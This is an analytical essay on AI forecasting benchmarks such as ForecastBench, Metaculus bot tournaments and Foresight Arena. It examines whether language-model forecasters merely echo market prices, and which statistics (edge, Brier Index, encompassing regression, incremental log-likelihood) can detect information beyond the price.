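In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues reported that GPT-4.5 had the best market-question score of any language model on ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard, even though OpenAI had released it in February and the benchmark had since tested several newer models. GPT-4.5 scored so well because it was copying the market prices in its prompts, as were several other models.

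### GPT-4.5's copied prices

GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the freeze values it was given. It submitted the exact freeze value on 26 of 122 questions, and the median gap between forecast and freeze value was half a percentage point.

The exact matches and the small gap are better evidence of echoing than the correlation. If the prices have a standard deviation of 33 points, which is plausible when many are near 0% or 100%, a forecaster that typically differs from them by 10 points, with no pattern to the differences, would still have a correlation of 0.96. A forecaster that halved every price would have a correlation of exactly 1. Exact matches can also mislead, because when the price is 1%, a forecaster that has never seen it may well say 1%. But in the paired runs in the previous section, ForecastBench's models generally moved a long way toward the price when they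 saw it.

Copying the market price also hid progress. The best Brier score on market questions improved by about 0.015 a year among models that saw the price and by 0.036 a year among models that didn't. A weak model and a strong one get the same score if both copy, so models appeared to improve less than half as fast on the leaderboard that allowed copying.

### Why an old price was not the best one to copy

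Bastani and colleagues point out that a model could do better by looking up the current price than by copying the ten-day-old freeze value. Suppose the budget contract costs 36 cents on the freeze date, and a deal between the parties then pushes it to 80 cents by the due date. If 80% is the right probability, copying the old price gives an expected Brier score of 0.354, and copying the new one gives 0.16.

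GPT-4.5 couldn't do this because the Institute ran its models without access to news. Traders would already have acted on any price change they could predict, so without newer information, the old price was also the best available guess at the current one. Copying it was therefore sensible unless GPT-4.5 had information the traders lacked. An outside team whose system can search the web has a better option.

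### The Brier Index

In March 2026, ForecastBench replaced the Brier score on its leaderboard with a 100-point scale, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

The index is 100 for perfect foresight, 50 for answering 50% to everything, and 0 for being certain and wrong every time. A forecaster who says 70% for every event that happens and 30% for every event that doesn't has a Brier score of 0.09 and an index of 70.

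The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster gets right. Kučinskas and colleagues note that a forecaster who gives 51% to everything that happens and 49% to everything that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time but scores only 51.

They also say that the index is a strictly proper scoring rule because it always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. A reader correctly objected to this in the comments. On a single question, the index is 100 minus the forecast's distance from the outcome in percentage points. A forecaster who believes the budget has a 45% chance would expect to score 50.5 by forecasting 45% and 55 by forecasting 0%. Over hundreds of questions, this incentive almost disappears because the index takes the square root of the average Brier score, which luck barely changes.

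### The copier line

ForecastBench's forecasters answer different sets of questions, so it adjusts their scores for difficulty. On market questions in the tournament, it measures difficulty by the Brier score of the due-date price. Dominus, whose analysis uses data up to 11 August 2026, traced the calculation through the benchmark's public code:

1. Take the forecaster's Brier score on each question and subtract the due-date price's score on the same question.
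2. Average the differences. (With the sign reversed, this average is the forecaster's edge over the due-date price.)
3. Add 0.0769, the due-date price's average Brier score over all the resolved market questions.
4. Convert the result to the Brier Index.

For example, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions, 0.0173 better than the due-date price's 0.1003. Subtracting that edge from 0.0769 gives 0.0596, which converts to about 75.6.

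A program that submits the due-date price has an edge of zero, so it scores (1 − √0.0769) × 100, or 72.26. A program that submits the freeze value misses the price's 0.0076 improvement in accuracy over the ten days, so it scores 70.93. Dominus calls these scores "copier lines".

| Forecaster | Edge over the due-date price | Brier Index on market questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cassi's May 2026 entry | 0.0220 | 76.6 |
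| Superforecaster median | 0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Copy of the due-date price | 0 | 72.26 |
| Copy of the freeze value | −0.0076 | 70.93 |
| 50% for everything | −0.173 | 50 |

Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than the lower line and 239 scored no better than the upper one. Dominus says nobody could reach the upper line by copying, because no prompt contained the due-date price. That seems wrong for systems with web access, which could look up the market price just before they submit. The 35 entries between the two lines did better than they would have by copying the price in the prompt, but copying a more recent price could account for all of that improvement.

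### The 527 tests

Any one of these scores could reflect luck, so Dominus tested 527 forecasters that each had at least 50 resolved market questions. Dominus resampled each forecaster's questions 2,000 times to see how much its average edge would vary with a different set of questions, then corrected for the number of tests, keeping the expected share of false findings to 5%. After this correction, 442 forecasters were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

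Dominus mistakenly describes the 442 as losing to the price they were shown. The adjusted score compares them with the due-date price, which is a harder standard. A perfect copy of the freeze value has a true edge of −0.0076, so with enough questions it would also count as losing.

Most of the 442 probably weren't echoing very closely, though. Some scored about 0.20 worse than the price, roughly the result of doing slightly worse than answering 50% to every question. A forecaster can lose by that much only if it departs from the price often and badly. Close copies of a recent price should be among the 85 forecasters that the test couldn't separate from the market.

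The absence of winners is weaker evidence than the number of losers, because many useful forecasters would fail the test. Cassi's interval implies a standard error of about 0.009, so a forecaster would need an edge of about 0.018 to pass even an uncorrected test. That is seven times the gain from correctly moving a 50% price to 55%. However, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* uses a different statistic and also finds that language models add almost nothing to the market price.

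Without the correction, two forecasters beat the price. Cassi's entry had an edge of 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403, p = 0.004), and the superforecaster median had an edge of 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354, p = 0.017). About 90 of the forecasters could plausibly have had no edge, and about two of those would beat the price by chance alone.

Dominus argues that these two results should be read without correction because other people had named both forecasters before the analysis. The argument is sound for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024. It is much weaker for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled out that system after it had topped the same leaderboard, largely on the same questions. New questions that resolve after August would be a fairer test.

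### How closely leading entries resemble the price

Dominus also counted how often forecasts came within half a percentage point of the market price. Among the top 30 entries, anonymous outside submissions had the highest rates. Red-lizard came that close on 67% of its questions, blue-turtle on 58% and green-plant on 47%.

Dominus's warning that resemblance doesn't prove copying matters most for the lower rates. About half of the market questions have a price near 0% or 100%, and two forecasters who separately think something is nearly impossible will often agree to within half a point. But those questions can't explain all of red-lizard's matches. If its questions were typical and it matched the price on every nearly settled one, it must still have matched on about a third of the rest. That would be surprising for a system that forecast without the price, though it could still have done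 its own research before adopting the market price.

Kučinskas and colleagues list an earlier Cassi entry, "ensemble_2_crowdadj", as one of the two best language-model systems at the time. Its name suggests that it adjusted its forecasts toward the crowd's. The Institute describes Cassi's method as a pipeline that breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. The description doesn't mention any adjustment toward the crowd.

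Adjusting toward the current price would improve most systems but couldn't by itself produce a positive edge over that price. If Cassi's edge is real, the system must also be using other information, which could come from its own research or from a better price for the same event on another market.

### The parity dispute

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published on 16 July 2026, said that several systems were now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked highest, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's was the first named system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. The Institute considered this significant because market questions often require judgment about one-off events, whereas dataset questions favour a program that can look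 up a lot of data.

If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall, a gap at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For the xAI and DeepMind systems, the figure was between 14% and 16%. These results are consistent with either equal accuracy or a moderate difference. The Institute acknowledged that the confidence intervals overlapped a lot and that the results fitted parity better than superiority. It also noted that it had last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time.

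Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days later, objected to comparing improving machines with a fixed human baseline. The superforecasters had answered once, in July 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, although research shows they do better in teams. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, also complained that the Institute hadn't examined whether the leading systems were forecasting independently or "aggregating market prices with extra steps".

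The frozen 2024 superforecaster baseline is a problem, but it doesn't necessarily favour the automated systems. ForecastBench compares each forecaster with the market price on the questions that forecaster answered, so the superforecasters' score depends on how far they beat the market of 2024. If markets have become more accurate since then, the newer systems have harder prices to beat. The small number of questions is a larger problem. Cassi's edge over the market price exceeds the superforecasters' by 0.0047, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.012.

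The objection about copying is strongest against the claim of overall parity with the superforecasters. ForecastBench's overall score is a simple average of the dataset score and the market score. A system that contributed nothing on market questions, and only copied the due-date price, would score 3.3 points below the superforecasters on that half. It could still match them overall by scoring 3.3 points above them on dataset questions. Cassi's market score is harder to dismiss this way because it is above both copier lines.

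Both sides of this dispute have quoted index numbers that change even when the forecasts don't. In April, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6 because the pool of resolved questions had become harder for the market and the figure in step 3 had risen from about 0.056 to 0.0769.

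Good Judgment converted its April figures back to Brier scores and concluded that the AI system's error was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With the August constant and the same edges, it would have been 33% larger. A comparison with the copier lines would have been more informative. By Dominus's calculation, the upper line, for a copy of the current price, was at 76.3 in April. The lower line, for a copy of the price in the prompt, was at about 74.8 if the ten-day penalty was the same then. The best AI system at that time scored between the two, slightly below the upper line.

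The Forecasting Research Institute said in July that it would run a new superforecaster round in autumn 2026, which would replace the 2024 forecasts. The round will settle the question about echoing only if the Institute also reports how AI forecasters and superforecasters each compare with the market prices they could see. No results appear to be public yet, but the claim that AI has reached parity is already being made with fewer caveats. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November after conversations with people at the Institute, says that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on questions like ForecastBench's.

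### The Financial Times test on interest rates

Also in July 2026, the Financial Times compared how well an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters predicted the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The available details come from Good Judgment, which quotes the newspaper selectively and has an interest in the result. The test went back to November 2024 and included controls to stop the AI from using later information. The system did about as well as the market, and the newspaper concluded that it "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs".

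The system's written explanations suggest why the two scores were so close. For the April 2026 meeting, it said it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices, as starting points for its forecast. These explanations don't prove that it echoed the market, but they name specific market sources, and the forecasts performed as an echo would. This is more direct evidence of echoing than anonymous ForecastBench entries' resemblance to a price.

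Good Judgment contrasts this with the superforecasters, who were certain of a cut in September 2025. The market was in the low 90s, and the AI system dropped below 90% before converging. The Fed did cut, but the superforecasters gained very little: their Brier score was zero, and the market's, at 92%, was 0.0064. Forecasting 100% was better than forecasting 92% only if the true chance was above 96%, and one correct outcome can't show that it was.

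The longer record is more persuasive. According to Good Judgment's *Featured > Alternative data*, an earlier Financial Times article found superforecasters 30% more accurate on average than futures markets on Fed decisions in 2024 and 2025. Good Judgment's *Featured > Monetary Policy Radar* quotes the same journalist, Joel Suss, as saying that they had also beaten the market in 2023. This suggests that it was possible to forecast better than the market and that the AI system didn't do so. But the Fed normally makes eight rate decisions a year, so the AI test can have covered only about 14, too few to detect a small edge over the market.

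Good Judgment makes the stronger claim that an AI system anchored to market trackers will always move when the market moves. Its example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures shifted toward no further rate rises and superforecasters correctly kept their forecasts unchanged. The collapse happened before the AI test began, so nobody knows what the system would have done. A system can also start from a market price and depart from it when it has a reason to.

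### Hiding the crowd on Metaculus

Metaculus opens questions to bots before the community prediction appears. By spring 2026 it had cut bots' time to answer from 24 hours to an hour and a half and was opening a new question every two hours, day and night.

The professionals forecast in a private tournament that the bots couldn't see. Metaculus gave them three days to forecast each question and opened the question to the bots for the last hour and a half. The professionals could see each other's forecasts and discuss them in comments, so the forecasts that make up the human benchmark may themselves have moved toward one another.

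The main comparison uses the median forecast of the professionals and the median of the ten bots that did best on other questions. (Numerical forecasts get an average instead.) The head-to-head score for a question is

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened / probability the professionals gave to it).

Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. The bots would score −20 if they gave 41% to an outcome that the professionals gave 50%.

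| Season | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Not significant (p = 0.935) |

For a year the bots showed no clear improvement relative to the professionals, and in the second quarter of 2025 Metaculus found them behind by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00001). In September, Wilson (2026) reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that the gap had almost closed in the spring 2026 season. The change since mid-2025 is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. The gap did not change significantly over the summer season.

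Wilson reports that nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. The professionals' median beat the bots' median on 64% of the spring questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins.

These results are better evidence of forecasting ability than a high ForecastBench market score, because the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models might pass the professionals by the middle of 2027. A team of the best bots had almost matched them when the spring season ended in April.

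### Bots against the community

The evidence comparing bots with the wider Metaculus community is older and more limited. In early 2025, Wilson and Bash copied 27 questions from the Quarterly Cup, a human tournament, into the bot tournament. They combined everyone's last forecasts from before the community prediction became visible and compared the result with the bot team's forecast. The community won by 4.8 points. They treated this as only a weak indication because there were so few questions and the scores were so irregular.

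More recent results come from the Metaculus Cup, where bots and people compete directly. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, with other AI systems second and fifth. But the Cup doesn't hide the community prediction for as long. It becomes visible while a question is still open, so entrants can revise their forecasts after seeing it.

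A bot could do well on Metaculus by copying the community prediction, which Metaculus reports has ranked in the top ten on its global leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. An exact copy would be unlikely to win, so the winning system probably did something more, but luck can strongly affect the result of a single season with hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

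A high rank in the Cup can also reflect how many questions a forecaster answered. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 people who had forecast on most of the questions, so it beat fewer than half of them. Many of the others it beat had answered only a few questions.

### Prices on other sites

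Metaculus can hide its own crowd's forecast from bots, but not forecasts published elsewhere. A typical spring question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026, and another was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Betting sites may list the first kind of question, and financial analysts publish forecasts for the second. A bot that finds the betting odds or the analysts' forecasts can echo them without seeing a Metaculus forecast.

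At least one leading bot has used other people's forecasts. ManticAI, which had the best result of any outside team in the first quarter of 2025, told Wilson and Bash that its data sources included news, Wikipedia, economic data and "external forecasts". It didn't say which forecasts these were, how often they covered the same event as the question, or how much weight it gave them. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, lists several news and web search tools and doesn't mention markets, but any of those tools could return an article that quotes market odds.

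The professionals could look up outside prices too. If both sides rely on the same price, their forecasts will be close together and the head-to-head score will be near zero, however well each could forecast without it. A rough estimate from the published intervals puts the standard deviation of the head-to-head score across questions at about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 and only about 18 in spring 2026, so the two teams' forecasts had become much more similar. Greater reliance on shared prices could explain this, but so could better research by the bots or easier questions. The summer results suggest that the standard deviation then rose to about 32, if that season had a similar number of questions.

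The results by question type are slight evidence against the idea that the bots caught up by finding market prices. On yes/no questions, which are the easiest to match with a betting contract, the bots' average score rose from −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025 to −2.51 in spring 2026. On numerical questions, which are harder to match, it rose even more, from −23.2 to 3.47. But Metaculus cautions against relying on these breakdowns because the samples are small. Published analyst forecasts could also have helped the bots with some of the numerical questions.

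Metaculus could test for echoing by recording any outside price for the same event when a question closes to bots. If bots matched professional forecasters only on questions with such a price, echoing would be the likely reason.

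## Statistical tests of information beyond the price

When a benchmark stores the market price next to each forecast, anyone can test whether the forecasts contain information the price lacks. The simplest measure, edge, shows whether a forecaster beat the price. The encompassing regression and the incremental log-likelihood can detect useful information even in forecasts that do worse than the price.

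### Edge gives the same ranking as the Brier score

A forecaster's edge on one question is the price's Brier score minus the forecaster's. When the market prices the budget's passage at 36% and the dissenting system forecasts 45%, the system's edge is 0.4096 − 0.3025 = 0.1071 if the budget passes and 0.1296 − 0.2025 = −0.0729 if it fails.

Now let several forecasters answer the same questions. Call the price's average Brier score A and a forecaster's average Brier score B. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so

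edge = A − B.

A depends only on the prices and the outcomes, so it is the same for every forecaster. Ranking forecasters from highest to lowest edge therefore gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest B. A different reference price would change A and every edge, but not the order.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, a June 2026 preprint by Vaticinus Research, checked this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found identical rankings every time, as the algebra implies. In the July 2024 round, GPT-4o with the market price in its prompt ranked first by edge, and 14 of the top 15 combinations of model and prompt included the price. A benchmark that published this ranking as a measure of independent insight would have rewarded models for copying the price well.

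Edge does show who beat the price, which a ranking alone doesn't. All 130 edges in that round were negative.

The proof fails when forecasters answer different questions. Among the 23 superforecasters in the preprint, the one with the highest edge (0.071) ranked only 15th by Brier score, having answered hard questions on which the price scored a poor 0.171. ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard accounts for difficulty using the due-date price's score, so its market ranking is a ranking by edge. If a benchmark instead estimates each question's difficulty from everyone's results, the price's score cancels out again, and adjusted edge and adjusted Brier score rank forecasters in the same order.

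Edge also penalises a forecaster that moves too far in the right direction. If the price is m, the forecast is r and the true chance is p, the expected edge is

2(r − m)(p − m) − (r − m)².

The expected edge is positive only if the forecaster moved from the price toward the true chance, p, and went less than twice the distance from the price to p. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 50% price, a 90% forecast and a true chance of 60%. The expected edge is −0.08, even though the forecaster was right that the price was too low and a contract bought at 50 cents would be worth 60 cents on average.

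### Foresight Arena and its sample sizes

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a benchmark that scores AI agents by how much more accurate their forecasts are than Polymarket prices. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov work for the company that built the benchmark. Each agent submits its forecasts in coded form before a deadline and reveals them afterwards, so agents can't copy one another. The benchmark records the market price at the deadline, and an agent's "Alpha Score" is the market price's average Brier score minus the agent's.

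This is the same quantity as edge. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call it a strictly harder criterion than the Brier score. A value above zero is harder to achieve than a respectable Brier score, but agents that answer the same markets will rank in the same order on both.

The timing of the reference price is a strength. The benchmark's standard agent forecasts in the last ten minutes before the deadline, so it has almost no chance to benefit from news that the price doesn't yet reflect. An agent that submits the deadline price scores zero on every question, whatever the outcome.

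For any other agent, the variance of the score on one question is 4p(1 − p)(r − m)². Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use this to calculate how many resolved forecasts a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true edge. They assume events with a 50% chance and forecasts that differ from the price by 15 points:

| True edge | Resolved forecasts needed | Rounds of seven markets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 796 |
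| 0.010 | 1,392 | 199 |
| 0.020 | 348 | 50 |
| 0.050 | 56 | 8 |

The larger edges are possible only when the price is badly wrong. Under the formula for expected edge, a forecast 15 points from the price has an edge of 0.02 only if the true chance is about 14 points from the price in the same direction. For the same forecast to have an edge of 0.05, the true chance has to be about 24 points from the price.

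Forecasts closer to the price need a smaller sample to detect the same edge, because their scores are less noisy. In the earlier example of a 50% price and a correct forecast of 55%, the edge is 0.0025, and the formula gives a sample of about 2,450 forecasts. (The earlier figure of 1,600 gave only an even chance of passing the test.) With forecasts 15 points from the price, detecting the same edge would take about 22,000.

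The paper's leaderboard lists real models by name, but its numbers come from a simulation. Three simulated agents had information about the true probabilities. After about 350 forecasts each, their edges were between 0.003 and 0.005, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest that a future version might score only the markets on which an agent clearly disagrees with the price. This would make the average edge look larger for an agent that copies the price on some markets, but it would hardly make that edge easier to detect, because the copied forecasts added neither signal nor noise.

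### The encompassing regression

Economists have long compared forecasts by asking how much weight each deserves when both are available. Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, applied this idea to predictions of American economic output. They fitted the equation

actual change = α + β × (change predicted by forecast 1) + γ × (change predicted by forecast 2) + error.

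If β is zero, forecast 1 has nothing useful that isn't already in forecast 2. If both coefficients differ from zero, each forecast contains something the other lacks. If both forecasts are noise, both coefficients should be zero, so Fair and Shiller don't force them to add up to one. (*AIA Forecaster* does force this in its own regression of outcomes on prices and model forecasts.)

For yes/no events, the usual version works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) uses a close relative of it to compare recession forecasts. The version in the Vaticinus preprint is

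log-odds of the event = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds of the price + β₂ × log-odds of the forecast.

The 36% market price on the budget question has log-odds of −0.575, and the dissenting system's 45% forecast has log-odds of −0.201. If past questions gave β₀ = 0, β₁ = 0.8 and β₂ = 0.2, the combined log-odds would be −0.500, a probability of about 38%. If β₂ were zero, a user who had the price could ignore the system.

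A negative coefficient doesn't necessarily mean a forecast is bad. Fair and Shiller imagine an early forecast, X, and a later survey in which only a third of the respondents use some new information, Y. The survey's average is X + Y/3, while the best forecast is X + Y. The regression recovers the best forecast by giving the survey a weight of 3 and the early forecast a weight of −2. The same arithmetic removed the shared crowd estimate from the vote-share forecasts.

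The coefficients become unstable when the forecast and the price are nearly the same. If a system copies the price exactly, coefficients of 1 and 0 predict outcomes just as well as 0 and 1, or 3 and −2, and no amount of data can distinguish them. Fair and Shiller encountered a milder form of this problem when comparing two commercial forecasting firms, whose predictions were too similar for the regression to show which was more informative.

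When a forecast closely copies the price, the regression can estimate the forecast's coefficient only from its small departures from the price. Suppose there are 256 questions on which the price has a Brier score of 0.069, as in the July 2024 round. Outcomes then typically differ from the price by √0.069, or 0.26. In a simple linear version of the regression, if the forecast typically departs from the price by 10 percentage points, with no pattern to the departures, its coefficient has a standard error of about 0.26 / (0.10 × √256) = 0.16. If it typically departs by one point, the standard error is 1.6, which is too large to show whether the forecast should get all the weight or none.

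In the Vaticinus preprint, showing models the price lowered the forecast's coefficient by a median of 0.19 across 17 model families. The preprint attributes the fall to the greater overlap between forecast and price, but its figures suggest that overlap explains at most a small part of it. The variance inflation factor, which the preprint uses to measure overlap, rose only from 1.3 to 1.6, which increases the coefficient's standard error by about 11%. Overlap also makes a coefficient noisier without biasing it up or down. Since all 17 families forecast the same 256 outcomes, the fall could be mostly chance, so it doesn't establish that the models stopped using their own information.

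### Incremental log-likelihood

We can avoid dividing credit between the price and the forecast by asking only how much better the two predict together than the price does alone. Fit one statistical model that uses the price, and another that uses both. A model's log-likelihood is the sum, over all questions, of the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The incremental log-likelihood is

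ΔLL = (log-likelihood with price and forecast − log-likelihood with price only) / N,

where N is the number of forecasts. The unit is the nat, named after the natural logarithm.

If adding a forecast correctly moves a 50% price to 55%, the expected gain is 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.50) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.50), or about 0.005 nats. For the budget, the expected gain from correctly moving 36% to 45% is about 0.017 nats.

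This measure credits the overconfident forecaster in Gu and colleagues' example. Suppose the price is always 50%, and the forecaster forecasts 90% for half the events and 10% for the rest. The events given 90% happen 60% of the time, and those given 10% happen 40% of the time. The regression shrinks the forecasts to 60% and 40%, which gains 0.020 nats per question, although the forecaster's edge is −0.08.

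An exact echo has a ΔLL of zero because the price already contains all the echo's information. A forecaster that picks numbers at random also has a true ΔLL of zero. ΔLL therefore shows whether a forecast adds information to the price, but a low value isn't evidence of echoing.

### The small-sample correction

An extra input can always help a fitted model fit some of the noise in its data, so even a useless forecast gets a positive ΔLL. In large samples, 2N × ΔLL for a useless forecast follows a chi-squared distribution with a mean of 1. Its expected ΔLL is therefore 1/(2N), which the correction subtracts. This amount is 0.002 nats for 250 questions, 0.010 for 50 and 0.018 for 28.

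*OpenMarket* (2026) gives an example of the same danger with a statistical model for Polymarket's up-or-down contracts. On all the data, including its training data, the model sorted outcomes slightly better than the market price (p = 0.001). On data it hadn't trained on, it did slightly worse than the price, with a Brier score of 0.165 against 0.163.

A more direct safeguard is to fit the models on half the questions and calculate the gain on the other half. A useless forecast can then easily have a negative gain.

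### Two years of models on ForecastBench

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* applied these measures to 370,972 forecasts on resolved market questions, from 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 to the GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 generations. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Its authors develop forecasting systems and declare no competing interests.

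After the correction, models added an average of 0.0012 nats beyond the price, about what a forecaster would add by correctly moving every 50% price to 52.5%. Before the correction the figure was 0.0046, so about three-quarters of the apparent contribution was a small-sample effect. A split-sample check on the July 2024 round gave −0.001, which also fits a contribution of roughly zero.

The preprint estimates that the contribution fell by 0.004 nats a year over the two years (95% interval 0.0017 to 0.0078), but this probably doesn't mean that newer models' forecasts contain less information. The corrected average for models released in 2026 is −0.0024, and the true value can't be negative, because the regression could give a forecast a weight of zero. Either the correction is too large for the recent rounds, or the outcomes that all the models shared happened to be unfavorable to them.

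Recent rounds also had only about 40 to 100 resolved questions, down from about 250 in earlier ones. The questions that resolve first may be ones where the market price was already close to certain, which would leave less for any forecaster to add. The evidence that models haven't improved on this measure is therefore stronger than the evidence that they have got worse.

Hundreds of model setups answered the same questions, so the number of forecasts overstates the strength of the evidence. Dominus counted 3,175 resolved market questions over a slightly longer period, so the results are based on at most a few thousand outcomes, many of them related.

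Showing models the price didn't lower their contribution. In the matched runs from July 2024, the uncorrected ΔLL was 0.0008 without the price and 0.0028 with it, and it fell in only one of the 17 model families. But a forecast that adds nothing to the price would average about 0.002 on 256 questions, so neither figure is evidence that the models had information beyond the price. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a well-informed model would set aside its own research after seeing a price.

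Outside teams' systems, many of which do research or use tools, added somewhat more, at 0.0040 nats. We would expect this if systems contribute by finding information that traders have missed. But the difference from the other models was barely significant (p = 0.04), and without the best of the 13 rounds, the outside systems' average was close to zero.

Most of the models' forecasts weren't close to the market price, so the preprint's description of language models as sitting at that price is accurate only for the close copiers. The variance inflation factor of 1.3 implies a correlation of only about 0.5 between the price and the forecasts of models that hadn't seen it. Those models added no information to the price because their disagreements with it were mostly wrong or random.

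### Which of these numbers can rank a model

A useful ranking should be similar on a different set of questions. The Vaticinus preprint tested this by splitting each round's questions into random halves, ranking the models on each half and correlating the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Measure | Split-half reliability, average over 25 rounds |
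| --- | --- |
| Brier score | 0.87 |
| Coefficient in the encompassing regression | 0.22 |
| Incremental log-likelihood | 0.09 |

Half a round contains less information than a whole one, so these numbers are somewhat low. A standard adjustment raises them to about 0.93, 0.36 and 0.17. Even then, a leaderboard based on the coefficient or on ΔLL would mostly reflect luck, and a high ΔLL in one round is not a good reason to single out a model.

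Combining many forecasters reduces some of the noise, so a group average can still be informative. But it doesn't remove the luck in outcomes that every forecaster in the group shares.

The low reliabilities don't rule out using ΔLL to rank forecasters. If every model's true contribution is close to zero, the ranking will be random even if the measure is fairly precise. The ranking might be more stable in a group that included some well-informed forecasters.

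Models given the price consistently get better Brier scores than models without it, so the score partly measures access to the price. Its reliability of 0.87 therefore doesn't make it a measure of contribution either. Edge has the same reliability because it produces the same ranking.

### The superforecasters' contribution

The Vaticinus preprint claims that superforecasters added about 0.09 nats beyond the price, about 75 times as much as the models. The ratio means little because the models' gain is so close to zero. But a gain of 0.09 nats would be very large, equivalent to correctly moving every 50% price to 71%.

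The figure comes from the 23 superforecasters who answered at least 20 of the 56 resolved market questions in the July 2024 round. Their average ΔLL was 0.109 before the correction and 0.091 after. On the same 56 questions, the preprint reports 0.084 nats for the superforecasters and −0.003 for the models. The 95% interval for the difference between the two groups is 0.004 to 0.177, so the data are consistent with anything from almost no advantage to a large one.

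The 1/(2N) correction may also be too small for these individual regressions. The superforecaster with the best Brier score, 0.013, answered only 20 questions. Forecasts that accurate almost perfectly separate the events that happened from those that didn't, so a regression on 20 questions can fit the outcomes far better than it would predict new ones. People had answered too few questions for the preprint's split-sample check. But the pooled regression on all the superforecasters, which overfits much less, gives 0.08 nats before correction, so small samples probably don't explain most of the result.

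### Ten days of newer information

The age of the reference price is a more serious problem. The preprint says only that it used a market price from a fixed time. It describes the corresponding number for dataset questions as a raw value from the data series, and this matches the freeze value, which is ten days old when forecasts are due. Karger and colleagues gave the superforecasters nine days to answer, and from about halfway through they could see and discuss each other's forecasts. They could therefore use news that came out after the reference price, including newer market prices.

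Someone who copied the latest price would then appear to add information. In the earlier example, a deal moves the budget price from 36% to a correct 80% between the freeze date and the due date. The expected gain from copying the new price is 0.8 × ln(0.80/0.36) + 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.64), or about 0.41 nats. If one question in five had a jump like this and the other prices didn't move, the copier would average 0.08 nats, close to the superforecasters' figure.

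The superforecasters' regression looks much as it would in that case. The pooled coefficient on their forecasts was 0.62, and the coefficient on the price was not distinguishable from zero. The regression can't separate two explanations for this pattern, because it could come from forecasts that combine the old price with later news or from forecasts that combine the old price with excellent private research.

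Fair and Shiller found a similar effect in economic forecasts. One survey collected its answers in the middle of the quarter, while the two commercial firms forecast near the beginning. For one quarter ahead, the survey contained substantial information that the firms' forecasts lacked. This advantage disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead, where a few extra weeks of news matter less.

Dominus's calculations offer a partial check, because they compare superforecasters with the due-date price:

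| | Vaticinus preprint, 56 questions | Dominus, 57 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score of the price | 0.131 | 0.1003 |
| Brier score of the superforecaster median | 0.087 | 0.0830 |
| Superforecasters' edge | 0.044 | 0.0173 |

The price's Brier score is 0.031 better in the second column. Dominus reports that the number of resolved questions rose from 56 to 57 in July 2026, a month after the preprint, so the other 56 are probably the same in both columns. The extra question could account for at most about 0.002 of the improvement.

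The rest most likely arose because the due-date price was ten days newer. The improvement is about four times the average ten-day improvement across all of ForecastBench, but a few large price movements could produce it. Four or five events whose prices rose from 36% to 80%, and which then happened, would be enough. The ten days before 21 July 2024 also included the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and his choice of a running mate, though it isn't clear how many of the questions depended on that news.

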